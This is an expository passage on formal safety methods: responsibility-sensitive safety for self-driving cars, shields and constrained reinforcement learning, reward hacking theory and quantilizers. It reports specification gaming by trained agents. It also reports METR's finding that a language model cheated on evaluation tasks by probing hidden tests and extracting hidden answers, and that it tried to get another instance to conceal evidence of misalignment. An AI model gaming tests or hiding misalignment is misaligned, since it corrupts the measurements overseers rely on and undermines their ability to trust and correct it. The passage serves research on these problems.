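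No theorem shows that a compliant car makes progress. An earlier version of the paper instead describes a demonstration in which a car that obeyed the constraints drove naturally through a difficult merge. A separate driving policy chooses among the permitted actions. About every 100 milliseconds, it scores up to roughly 10,000 options, such as overtaking a particular car on the left, for speed, route and comfort. Part of this policy can be a trained network, since RSS can check its commands as the car drives.

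Such checks are still far from a guarantee for today's learned driving systems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews systems in which neural networks turn sensor data into driving plans, and finds that most public work on them reports better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need mechanisms that constrain or monitor the network while it drives.

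### Who chooses the numbers

The two worked distances, 102.75 and 38.75 metres, come from the same proof. They differ by 64 metres only because they assume different braking rates for the rear car. An earlier version of the paper used a single braking limit for both cars, as in the shorter calculation, and the 2018 revision separated the two limits.

The choice affects both traffic and safety. If cars are 5 metres long and drive at 30 m/s, one lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour at the longer distance and nearly 2,500 at the shorter. But if a car keeps the shorter distance, 38.75 metres, and worn tyres limit its braking to 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the front car after 3.3 seconds at a relative speed of about 19 m/s (69 km/h). The proof is still valid in this case because it assumes that the car brakes at 8 m/s².

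Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the parameters to discussion with regulators, and recent work uses a range of values. *SafeCast* (2025), which builds RSS into a system for predicting other cars' movements, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on motorways and estimates parameters from driving data, partly to avoid excessive caution. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses values connected with UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Its formula is similar but leaves out acceleration during the response time and adds 2 metres for the gap at standstill. The table applies these values to two cars at 30 m/s.

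| Choice of parameters | ρ (s) | a (m/s²) | b_min (m/s²) | b_max (m/s²) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 102.75 |
| Rear car brakes harder | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 38.75 |
| First example with *SafeCast*'s response time | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 93.2 |
| UN Regulation 157 values | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 72.7 |

Driving data can help answer questions such as how quickly a system responds or how hard cars brake in the rain, but how rare an event must be before a car may ignore it is a value judgement. For example, if one front car in 10,000 can brake harder than b_max, somebody has to decide whether to raise b_max, which would lengthen every gap on the road. RSS takes that decision as an input.

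Any fixed set of parameters will also be wrong some of the time. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites calibration studies in which parameters that matched average human driving could be too lax for bad conditions and too strict for good ones. It proposes using a model that interprets images and text to adapt the safety margins to the scene. This could well be better than using the same margins in sun and on ice, but it adds the model to the trusted base, because the safety of the distance then depends on how accurately the model assesses the road.

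*ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a tool for generating near-crash test scenarios, notes that the RSS distance can exceed what a car needs to avoid a collision. In the first example, a rear car that does not accelerate during its response time and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs a gap of only 30 metres. A breach of the rule is therefore poor evidence that a crash was close. New system designs can increase the required distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. If the connection added 0.2 seconds to the response time, the required distance in the first example would be 112.4 metres.

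The industry has agreed on a standard for the assumptions, but it leaves much of this choice open. The engineering association IEEE (2022) issued the standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. The standard sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model. It applies to safety models in general, and a companion paper from IEEE describes how several of them use such assumptions. According to the IEEE working group, an amendment followed in 2025, and a separate document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on implementing the standard. A draft listed by IEEE describes methods for choosing the values and checking the choice.

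RSS's backers had a large part in this. Jack Weast of Intel, who helped write a revision of the RSS paper, chaired the working group for more than two years. In slides published by the US standards agency NIST, he presented RSS as a technology-neutral performance benchmark for regulators. Competitors were also involved. IEEE (2022) reported in June that Weast had stepped down, that Francesca Favaro of Waymo had become acting chair, and that Kevin Gay of Uber was secretary.

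### Sensor errors, pedestrians and blame

The proof takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given, but the sensors can miss a lorry, or detect one that is not there and make the car brake hard in front of somebody. To address both dangers, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three separately engineered sensing systems, for example using cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system makes each kind of error with probability at most p per hour, and errors in two systems coincide at most c times as often as they would by chance, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp² per hour. With p at one in 100,000 and c = 1, this is 0.6 in a billion. Testing each system for about 100,000 hours would then be enough, instead of testing the combined system for a billion hours.

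The weak point is c. The paper argues that sensors fail in different ways: in fog, a camera tends to miss objects, while lidar tends to report objects that do not exist. That is plausible, but 100,000 hours of data cannot confirm it. If one in a hundred of the camera's misses coincided with a lidar miss, joint misses would occur once in ten million hours, a hundred times the target rate, and the data would have only about a 1 per cent chance of containing one. *Argus* (2025), which describes a safety layer that takes over from a learned driving system when it detects a hazard, states explicitly that its guarantee relies on "accurate perception and dynamics".

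Pedestrians are harder to fit into a rule based on lanes, since they can turn on the spot and step out from anywhere. RSS covers them by changing the parameters and specifying who has priority, which on a residential street is the pedestrian. If a person standing still has a response time of half a second and accelerates and brakes at no more than 2 m/s², she can move 50 centimetres before stopping, so cars must be able to stop outside that radius. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a radius of roughly 15 metres, although its distance formula gives about 5 with the same values.

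A child hidden behind a parked car is the hardest case. In an earlier version of the paper, the car was to blame for hitting a pedestrian unless the car had stopped, the pedestrian ran into its side, or the pedestrian was moving faster than a set limit. The 2018 revision lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly enter its path. A regulator could still demand more caution near a school, because the speeds a car must allow for can vary with the place. RSS provides a parameter for this, but no method for deciding how much caution is needed near a school.

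The definition of responsibility also leaves gaps. Suppose a red car swerves at the last moment around a stopped blue car, and the yellow car behind it, boxed in on both sides, hits the blue one. The yellow car may have followed the rule throughout, since RSS let it assume that the red car was keeping a safe distance. The red car broke the rule but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that responsibility is unclear here. They prove that no such accident can happen if everyone follows the rule, but this is little help to a court when a driver has broken it. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) instead measures how far one road user's movement reduces the actions open to another. By that measure, the car that braked for a plastic bag would presumably bear some responsibility for the tailgater's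 crash. RSS assigns it none, but has the practical advantage that an investigator can check its answer from a log of speeds and distances, once someone has set the parameters.

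## Restricting a learning agent to actions that keep a rule

RSS checks a driving policy's commands against a formula that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derived by hand. Shielding computes such a check automatically from a written rule and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shielding to reinforcement learning agents, which try actions, receive a numerical reward after each, and come to prefer actions that lead to more reward. Such an agent will also try dangerous actions unless something stops it. A shield blocks any action that would leave the agent without a guaranteed way to keep the rule.

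### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

The rule has to be a formula in linear temporal logic, whose time operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank as an example. To limit wear, its inlet valve must stay closed for at least three seconds once it closes:

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

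This formula means that whenever the valve is open now and closed one second later, it is also closed two and three seconds from now. A similar formula covers opening, and two more require that the tank never run dry and never reach its limit of 100 litres.

A program translates the rule, which must be a safety property, into an automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states that follows a run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule. For the valve, the automaton's states must record how recently the setting changed.

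The environment model lists what can happen after each action. For the tank, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. Combining the model with the automaton gives a game in which each state pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton. The tank's game has 602 states. The agent picks actions, the environment picks any outcome that the model permits, and the agent loses if the run reaches the error state. Because the environment is treated as an opponent, the guarantee holds for every outcome the model permits.

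The program then works backwards from the states that break the rule. Let W₀ be the set of states where the rule is still intact, and let δ(s, a, e) be the state that follows s after action a and outcome e. Then

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \exists a\ \forall e\ \ \delta(s,a,e) \in W_k \,\}$$

Each round removes the states in which every action might lead out of the current set. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set W (the "winning region") contains exactly the states from which the agent can keep the rule forever. The shield allows an action if all its possible outcomes lie in W. In the tank example, it forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres.

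### A robot near a cliff

In a game small enough to work out by hand, a robot stands on one of the positions 0 to 4, with a cliff at 5, and has a speed of 0, 1 or 2. At each step it changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves forward by the new speed. The rule is G(position < 5).

W₀ contains 15 states, five positions with three speeds each. At position 4 and speed 2, the robot has not broken the rule, but it can slow down only to speed 1, which takes it to position 5. The first round removes this state. The second round removes nothing. At position 3 and speed 2, for example, the robot can slow to speed 1, reach position 4, and stop there. So W has 14 states. The shield's decisions near the cliff are as follows, though the robot's current speed may already rule out some of the choices.

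| Position | New speed 0 | New speed 1 | New speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | allowed | allowed | blocked: arrives at 4 with speed 2 |
| 3 | allowed | allowed: arrives at 4 with speed 1 | blocked: over the cliff |
| 4 | allowed | blocked: over the cliff | blocked: over the cliff |

A check that looked only one step ahead would get positions 3 and 4 right, but it would allow speed 2 at position 2, after which no safe action would remain.

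The proof that the shield works is an induction like the one for RSS. The robot starts in W, every state in W has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads back into W, so the robot never leaves W. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some course of events consistent with the model would then lead to a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards.

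The shield allows the robot to stand still forever. It also allows the robot to drive off at speed 1, speed up to 2, slow to 1 and stop at position 4 after three steps. If the agent is rewarded for being at position 4, it will learn to drive there, and if it is only penalised for using energy, it will learn to stand still. A misleading reward would produce bad behaviour that the shield would not block. Adding "F(position = 4)" to the rule would not help, because it is a liveness property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that a shield can at most keep the agent out of states from which the goal is unreachable. Here position 4 is reachable from every state in W, so the robot could still stand at 0 forever unless its learning method made it try every action now and then.

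### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In the first, robots in two grid worlds had to visit coloured regions without hitting walls, and in one of these worlds they also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps. In the second, a neural network learned to drive a car around a block. In the third, another network played Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The fourth was the water tank. Computing a shield took at most 2 seconds in every case where they report the time.

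The shielded agents broke no rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. The theorem predicts that shielded agents will break no rules if the simulation matches the model, so their result mainly confirms that the software worked. The effect on learning was less predictable. Shielded agents learned faster in most settings, and in Seaquest the score was unaffected. But in the larger grid world, only one version of the shield led the robot to the best route. That version let the robot rank three actions by preference and did not punish it for proposing unsafe ones.

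The Seaquest shield also read its inputs from the simulator's state, which a shield on a real submarine could not do, while the agent saw only the screen. If a shield relied on a camera, its guarantee would depend on the camera and the image recognition working correctly.

### Bounding the average cost instead

Constrained reinforcement learning takes a different approach to safety. Its usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, together with a reward. The constrained version adds a cost c for undesirable events and a limit d on the expected total:

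$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. If a fall has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, then, ignoring the discount, the robot may fall in one run in a hundred. The limit applies to the average, so a limit of 1 allows both a cost of 1 in every run and a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred.

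With d = 0, a policy that satisfies the constraint never falls, exactly as with the shield. The methods differ most during training. Lagrangian methods, a common family of algorithms, maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, and raise λ while the cost is over the limit. An agent that starts without a model has to incur the cost to learn what causes it, so the robot must go over the cliff. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods often work well in practice but cannot provably guarantee safety at any time. The guarantee is missing even after training, because nobody has proved that the trained network meets the limit.

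A shield's guarantee covers every run from the start of training, but only while the shield is on. An agent whose unsafe choices are always corrected may never learn to avoid them, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the correcting shield in place after training. Constrained learning is still the more natural choice when people care about the average, as with energy use, or when nobody can supply a model.

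*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a shield to solve a constrained reinforcement learning problem with strict safety guarantees during and after learning. Earlier methods with such guarantees relied on linear programming, which scales poorly.

### Outcomes missing from the model

Suppose the floor is icy and the robot's brakes sometimes fail, so it keeps its speed for another step. The shield computed above still lets it arrive at position 4 with speed 1, where a single brake failure sends it over the cliff. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the game counts as won once the environment does something the model excludes, and the shield then allows every action. After that, the guarantee holds only vacuously. Könighofer and colleagues advise defining a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states outside the winning region.

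Adding brake failure to the model as a possible outcome repairs the proof. But enough failures in a row can carry any moving robot over the cliff, so W shrinks to the five states with speed 0, and the shield prevents the robot from moving at all.

The other obstacle is the number of states. One robot on this track has 15 states, but eight have 15⁸, or about 2.6 billion, and ten have 577 billion. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods handle billions of states, and real applications may need far more. Leaving out whatever does not affect safety, such as the robot's destination, reduces the number. The shield for Alshiekh and colleagues' car received only the side on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. Building a model also takes expertise and engineering effort, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason shields see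 limited use. It offers a tool and ready-made practice environments to reduce the effort. Some developers of language-model agents also block actions before they run, but by checking them against fixed rules.

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead does not have to compute the whole game. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues built one in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), using the game emulator as the model. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. Their shield made the agents safer overall, but it can miss a danger beyond its horizon, just as a one-step check misses the lost state at position 4.

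### Accepting a small risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that use probabilities instead of the worst case. If the icy brakes fail one time in ten, a robot that arrives at position 3 with speed 1 and tries to stop will fall with probability 0.01, because the brakes must fail twice. At position 4 the probability is 0.1. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 would let the robot drive as far as position 3.

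Könighofer and colleagues tried this with a simulated delivery drone that the wind pushed off course 5 per cent of the time. They computed the risk over the next 20 steps and used thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 per cent. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. With a threshold of zero, the drone took a long route around the buildings and earned a lower reward. The drones allowed some risk flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and learned faster than both the zero-risk drone and the unshielded one.

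A threshold for each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues describe a task with four steps, each offering a safe action and one that leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The limit for the whole task is also 0.1. At each step, the shield allows the risky action because the agent could still choose only safe actions from then on. If the agent takes the risky action every time, the run ends in disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34 per cent.

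Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a shield cannot always keep the risk of an accident within a permitted limit without interfering with policies that already meet that limit. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a button that causes an accident, and the permitted risk is 50 per cent. A policy that presses the button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that presses it in both always causes an accident. A shield that observes the agent in room 1 has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2. If the shield allows both buttons, it is unsafe, and if it blocks either, it interferes with a safe policy. Similar examples exist for every permitted risk strictly between 0 and 100 per cent.

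Heck and colleagues give up some permissiveness to keep the guarantee. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that the agent has proposed, as long as the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In the coin example, it would end up allowing the button in whichever room the agent tried it first. They tested the shields on models with up to 87,000 states. For an agent trained without regard to safety, the table shows the probability of reaching a bad state and the share of the agent's choices allowed under each shield.

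| Task and permitted risk | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Limit on each action | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, allows 77% | 47.9%, allows all | 4.7%, allows 84% |
| Large drone model, 5% | 91.2% | 0%, allows 16% | 0%, allows 16% | 5.0%, allows 25% |
| Large drone model, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, allows 16% | 13.9%, allows 92% | 19.7%, allows 73% |

A limit on each action can work better when the threshold happens to suit the task, as in the last row, but the first row shows why nobody should rely on this.

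Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is safe and still admits every safe policy. This is possible because their agent must divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states before it knows which one will occur. In the coin example, the agent would have to assign the whole budget to one room before the toss. That leaves no budget for the other room, so the shield can allow the button in the first.

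### Learning the model from data

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate these probabilities from samples and compute an interval for each one, such that all the intervals together contain the true values with 95 per cent confidence. The shield then assumes the worst values in the intervals. In three simulated environments, with two variants of each, these shields met the required safety level. Shields that used the single most likely values often fell short when the number of samples was small or moderate. The experiments are a rough check, with 15 episodes per evaluation and three random seeds, so most of the confidence in the method has to come from the proof. Because the shields were cautious, agents earned less reward when samples were few, and sometimes the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the threshold.

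*ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of the risk instead of a model, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model and the shield while the agent trains. Safety then has to be balanced against exploration, because an agent that avoids every doubtful action collects no data about whether those actions are dangerous.

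Even a large sample cannot show that an outcome is impossible. If the robot's brakes worked in all of 20,000 trials, the method's 95 per cent interval for the probability of brake failure alone would still include rates up to about one in 5,400. To exclude outcomes that never appeared in the data, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have to assume either that they already know which transitions are possible or that they know a minimum probability for every possible transition. If brake failure is rarer than that minimum, the learned model can leave it out, as the handwritten one did.

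## Reward functions satisfied in unintended ways

The shield kept the robot from going over the cliff, but whether the robot drove anywhere depended on its reward. A reward function is also a formal specification. Unlike a rule, it gives every policy a score, and training searches for a policy with a high one. Policies with similar scores can behave very differently, and nothing in the search favors the one that people intended.

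OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that its researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say that the point is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

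In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what its designer wanted. They had collected about 60 examples. When the objective is a reward, this behaviour is usually called reward hacking. In one case, an agent was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. It turned the red block upside down instead. The reward could rule this out by also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to forget one of these conditions.

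A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The simulator's physics allowed this, so the environment model was wrong as well as the reward. Human judges can also be fooled. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the object.

The boat's points were a shaping reward, meaning a bonus for steps on the way to the real goal. One kind of shaping reward provably cannot cause circling. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. If the discount γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the bonuses over an endless run add up to

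$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because every term after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the starting state, so all policies that start there receive the same amount, and the bonus cannot change which of them is best. This guarantee covers only the bonus. The designer still has to get the reward for the goal itself right.

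Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a slightly wrong reward may do no harm while the learning algorithm is too poor to find the loophole, but a better algorithm might find it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Language models now find loopholes in the tests that measure them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a model software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

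In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same tools, though its post gives no percentage. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model tried to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends mostly on how METR treats these cheating attempts.

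| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Counting the attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, it judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

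The cheating rate is also hard to interpret. METR believes it depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, and can only count the attempts it detects. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR found the obviousness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to have another instance conceal evidence of misalignment. "No detected cheating" is a measurable proxy for honesty, and as with any other proxy, a model can learn in training to satisfy it without being honest.

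### Hackable pairs of rewards

These cases show that a reward can fail, but not which rewards are safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a mathematical question. They compare two reward functions: the true reward, which captures everything people care about, and the proxy, which the agent optimises. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals that policy π earns under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to a set Π of policies, if

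$$\exists\, \pi,\pi' \in \Pi:\quad J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy total can never reduce the true total. This holds whatever route training takes, which is useful because nobody can predict it.

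Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1), but the owner asks only for a clean attic, so the proxy is (1, 0, 0). The pair is hackable because the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

If the owner asks for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is (1, 1, 0), and the pair is unhackable. To score higher on this proxy, the robot has to clean at least one more of the two listed rooms, and the most it can lose is the kitchen, which is worth no more than the room it gained.

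Small changes in what people value can make a safe proxy unsafe. Suppose the proxy gives the attic, bedroom and kitchen 1 point each, while their true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2. This pair of reward functions is unhackable. If the kitchen's true reward is 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen on the proxy (2 against 1) but lower on the true reward (2.5 against 3).

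### The theorem for stochastic policies

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or not. The proxy (1, 1, 0) becomes hackable if the robot can also follow a stochastic policy, which cleans a room with some probability. A robot that cleans each room with probability 0.5 has an expected true reward of 1.5 and an expected proxy reward of 1. If it instead cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.4 each and the kitchen with probability 0.8, the expected true reward rises to 1.6 and the expected proxy reward falls to 0.8. An agent that optimised the proxy would prefer the first policy, which is worse for the owner.

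Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every finite environment, two rewards are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof is easiest to follow for the cleaning robot. A policy is a list of three probabilities p, and its expected reward is the sum p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃, which mathematicians write as p · r. A robot that cleans every room with probability 0.5 can change its probabilities a little in any direction. Let u and v be the true reward and the proxy, each scaled to length 1, and let the robot change its probabilities in the direction d = u − v. Then

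$$u\cdot d = 1 - u\cdot v > 0, \qquad v\cdot d = u\cdot v - 1 < 0$$

because the product u · v of two different vectors of length 1 is always less than 1. The true reward rises and the proxy falls, so the pair is hackable. The argument fails only if u = v, in which case the rewards rank all policies identically, or if one reward is zero everywhere and cannot be scaled to length 1.

In a general environment, visit counts replace the probabilities of cleaning a room. A visit count is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes a given action in a given state. The expected reward is still a sum of rewards multiplied by visit counts. The harder part of the proof is to show that an agent can move the visit counts slightly in every direction that the environment's dynamics allow. Skalse and colleagues show this for any policy that takes every action with positive probability. Two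 different reward functions can still be equivalent in such an environment, for example if they differ only by the shaping bonus described above.

### Smaller sets of policies

The theorem still applies if we ignore bad policies, which training is unlikely to end with. For the proxy (1, 1, 0), the best possible score is 2. A robot that always cleans the attic and the bedroom but never the kitchen scores 2 and is worth 2 to the owner. One that cleans the first two rooms 95 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores 1.9 and is worth 2.9. Both are within 0.1 of the best score, but the proxy and the true reward rank them in opposite orders. Both are also nearly deterministic, so excluding very random policies does not help. Skalse and colleagues prove both points in general.

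The theorem still applies with a shield like the one that blocks the cliff robot's unsafe moves, because the shield leaves a smaller environment with fewer actions, and the theorem covers all the stochastic policies in that environment. However, the shield can make hacking less harmful because it removes the worst outcomes.

The result changes if the set of policies is finite, as it is when the robot may not randomise. Skalse and colleagues then prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The idea is to change the true reward gradually into its negative. At the end, every preference has reversed, so there must be a first moment at which two policies that used to differ have the same value. The reward at that moment has reversed no preference, but it no longer distinguishes everything the true reward does. (Their statement asks only for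 two policies that behave differently. It actually needs more variety, since with just two policies a proxy can only agree, disagree or tie.)

This is of limited help because the construction starts from the true reward, which the designer cannot write down. Language models also normally sample their words from a probability distribution, so the theorem about stochastic policies is the relevant one for them.

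Skalse and colleagues conclude from the theorem that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable", and that people should treat them as aids to training and validate the resulting policy before using it. But they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if the two policies that make it so differ in true value by only a millionth, or if no training process would ever find them. For example, solving climate change would earn a low dishwashing reward and a high true reward, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy. The theorem rules out a general guarantee against hacking, but experiments are needed to measure how often hacking occurs. In one set of experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, researchers built proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking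 in five.

### A bound on an unknown cost

If almost no proxy is safe to optimise without limit, a designer can limit the optimisation. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which does this with a guarantee. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how often they would take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1).

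Suppose each action a also has a cost c(a) that the designer cannot specify. It may be zero but never negative. Let D(a) be the probability of a under the trusted distribution, and suppose the expected cost of that distribution is at most C. The quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the probability and scales it up to 1, so it chooses any action with probability at most D(a)/q. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]}{q} \;\le\; \frac{C}{q}$$

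where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses a. With C = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most 0.01.

Suppose people choose equally often among 1,000 plans, one of which causes a disaster with a harm of 1. Copying people then has an expected harm of 0.001. A quantilizer that picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest proxy scores has an expected harm of 0.01 if the disastrous plan is among them, because it chooses that plan 1% of the time. If the disastrous plan has the highest score, an agent that simply maximises the proxy always chooses it. The proof requires that people rarely choose the disastrous plan, but not that anyone knows which plan it is.

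No other strategy has a better guarantee for the same proxy performance. If a strategy chose some action a with probability greater than D(a)/q, the whole hidden cost might come from that action, in which case the expected cost would exceed C/q. If the trusted distribution never includes the action, the expected cost has no limit. *When to use quantilization* notes that penalising unusual actions does not solve this, because an agent that maximises the proxy minus such a penalty still tends to settle on a single action, which may be the harmful one.

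A quantilizer achieves a lower expected score than a maximiser. If the 1,000 plans have proxy scores from 1 to 1,000, copying people gives an average of 500.5, the quantilizer gives 950.5, and maximising gives 1,000. The loss is small here, but it would be large if one plan were worth a million, because the quantilizer would choose that plan only once in a hundred times. A smaller q raises the expected score but weakens the bound on the expected cost. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer always chooses the top plan, and the bound is 1.

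The bound also relies on the cost never being negative. Suppose half of the actions cause a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other half a hidden benefit of 1,000. The trusted distribution then has an average cost of zero, but if the harmful actions score higher on the proxy, the quantilizer chooses only those. In such cases, copying the trusted distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, the agent had to drive a car to a finishing line but was rewarded for how far to the right the car was. In another, it had to make a one-legged robot hop forwards but was rewarded for how far the robot leaned. The third was a pinball game in which the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated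 as undesirable. Carey trained networks on the highest-scoring part of a set of human games and compared them with networks trained on all the games and with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than it on the true reward. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer did substantially better only at hopping, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse at the other two tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, and the bound does not strictly apply to the networks because they only approximate a quantilizer. Each result comes from five training runs.

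### Many steps

The proof covers a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and people take each with probability 0.1, so they cause the disaster with probability 0.001. If the three actions have the highest proxy scores at their steps, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes each of them every time, and the disaster is certain. The bound has grown from C/q to C/q³, which is 1 in this example. The shields that limited the risk of each action but not of the whole run had the same problem.

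The designer could instead apply the quantilizer to complete runs, choosing at random from the best tenth of action sequences. The bound is then 0.01 again, however long the runs are. But the agent can make any particular sequence at most ten times as likely as people do. Over 100 steps, this averages to a factor of only 1.023 per step, so a long run would look very much like imitation.

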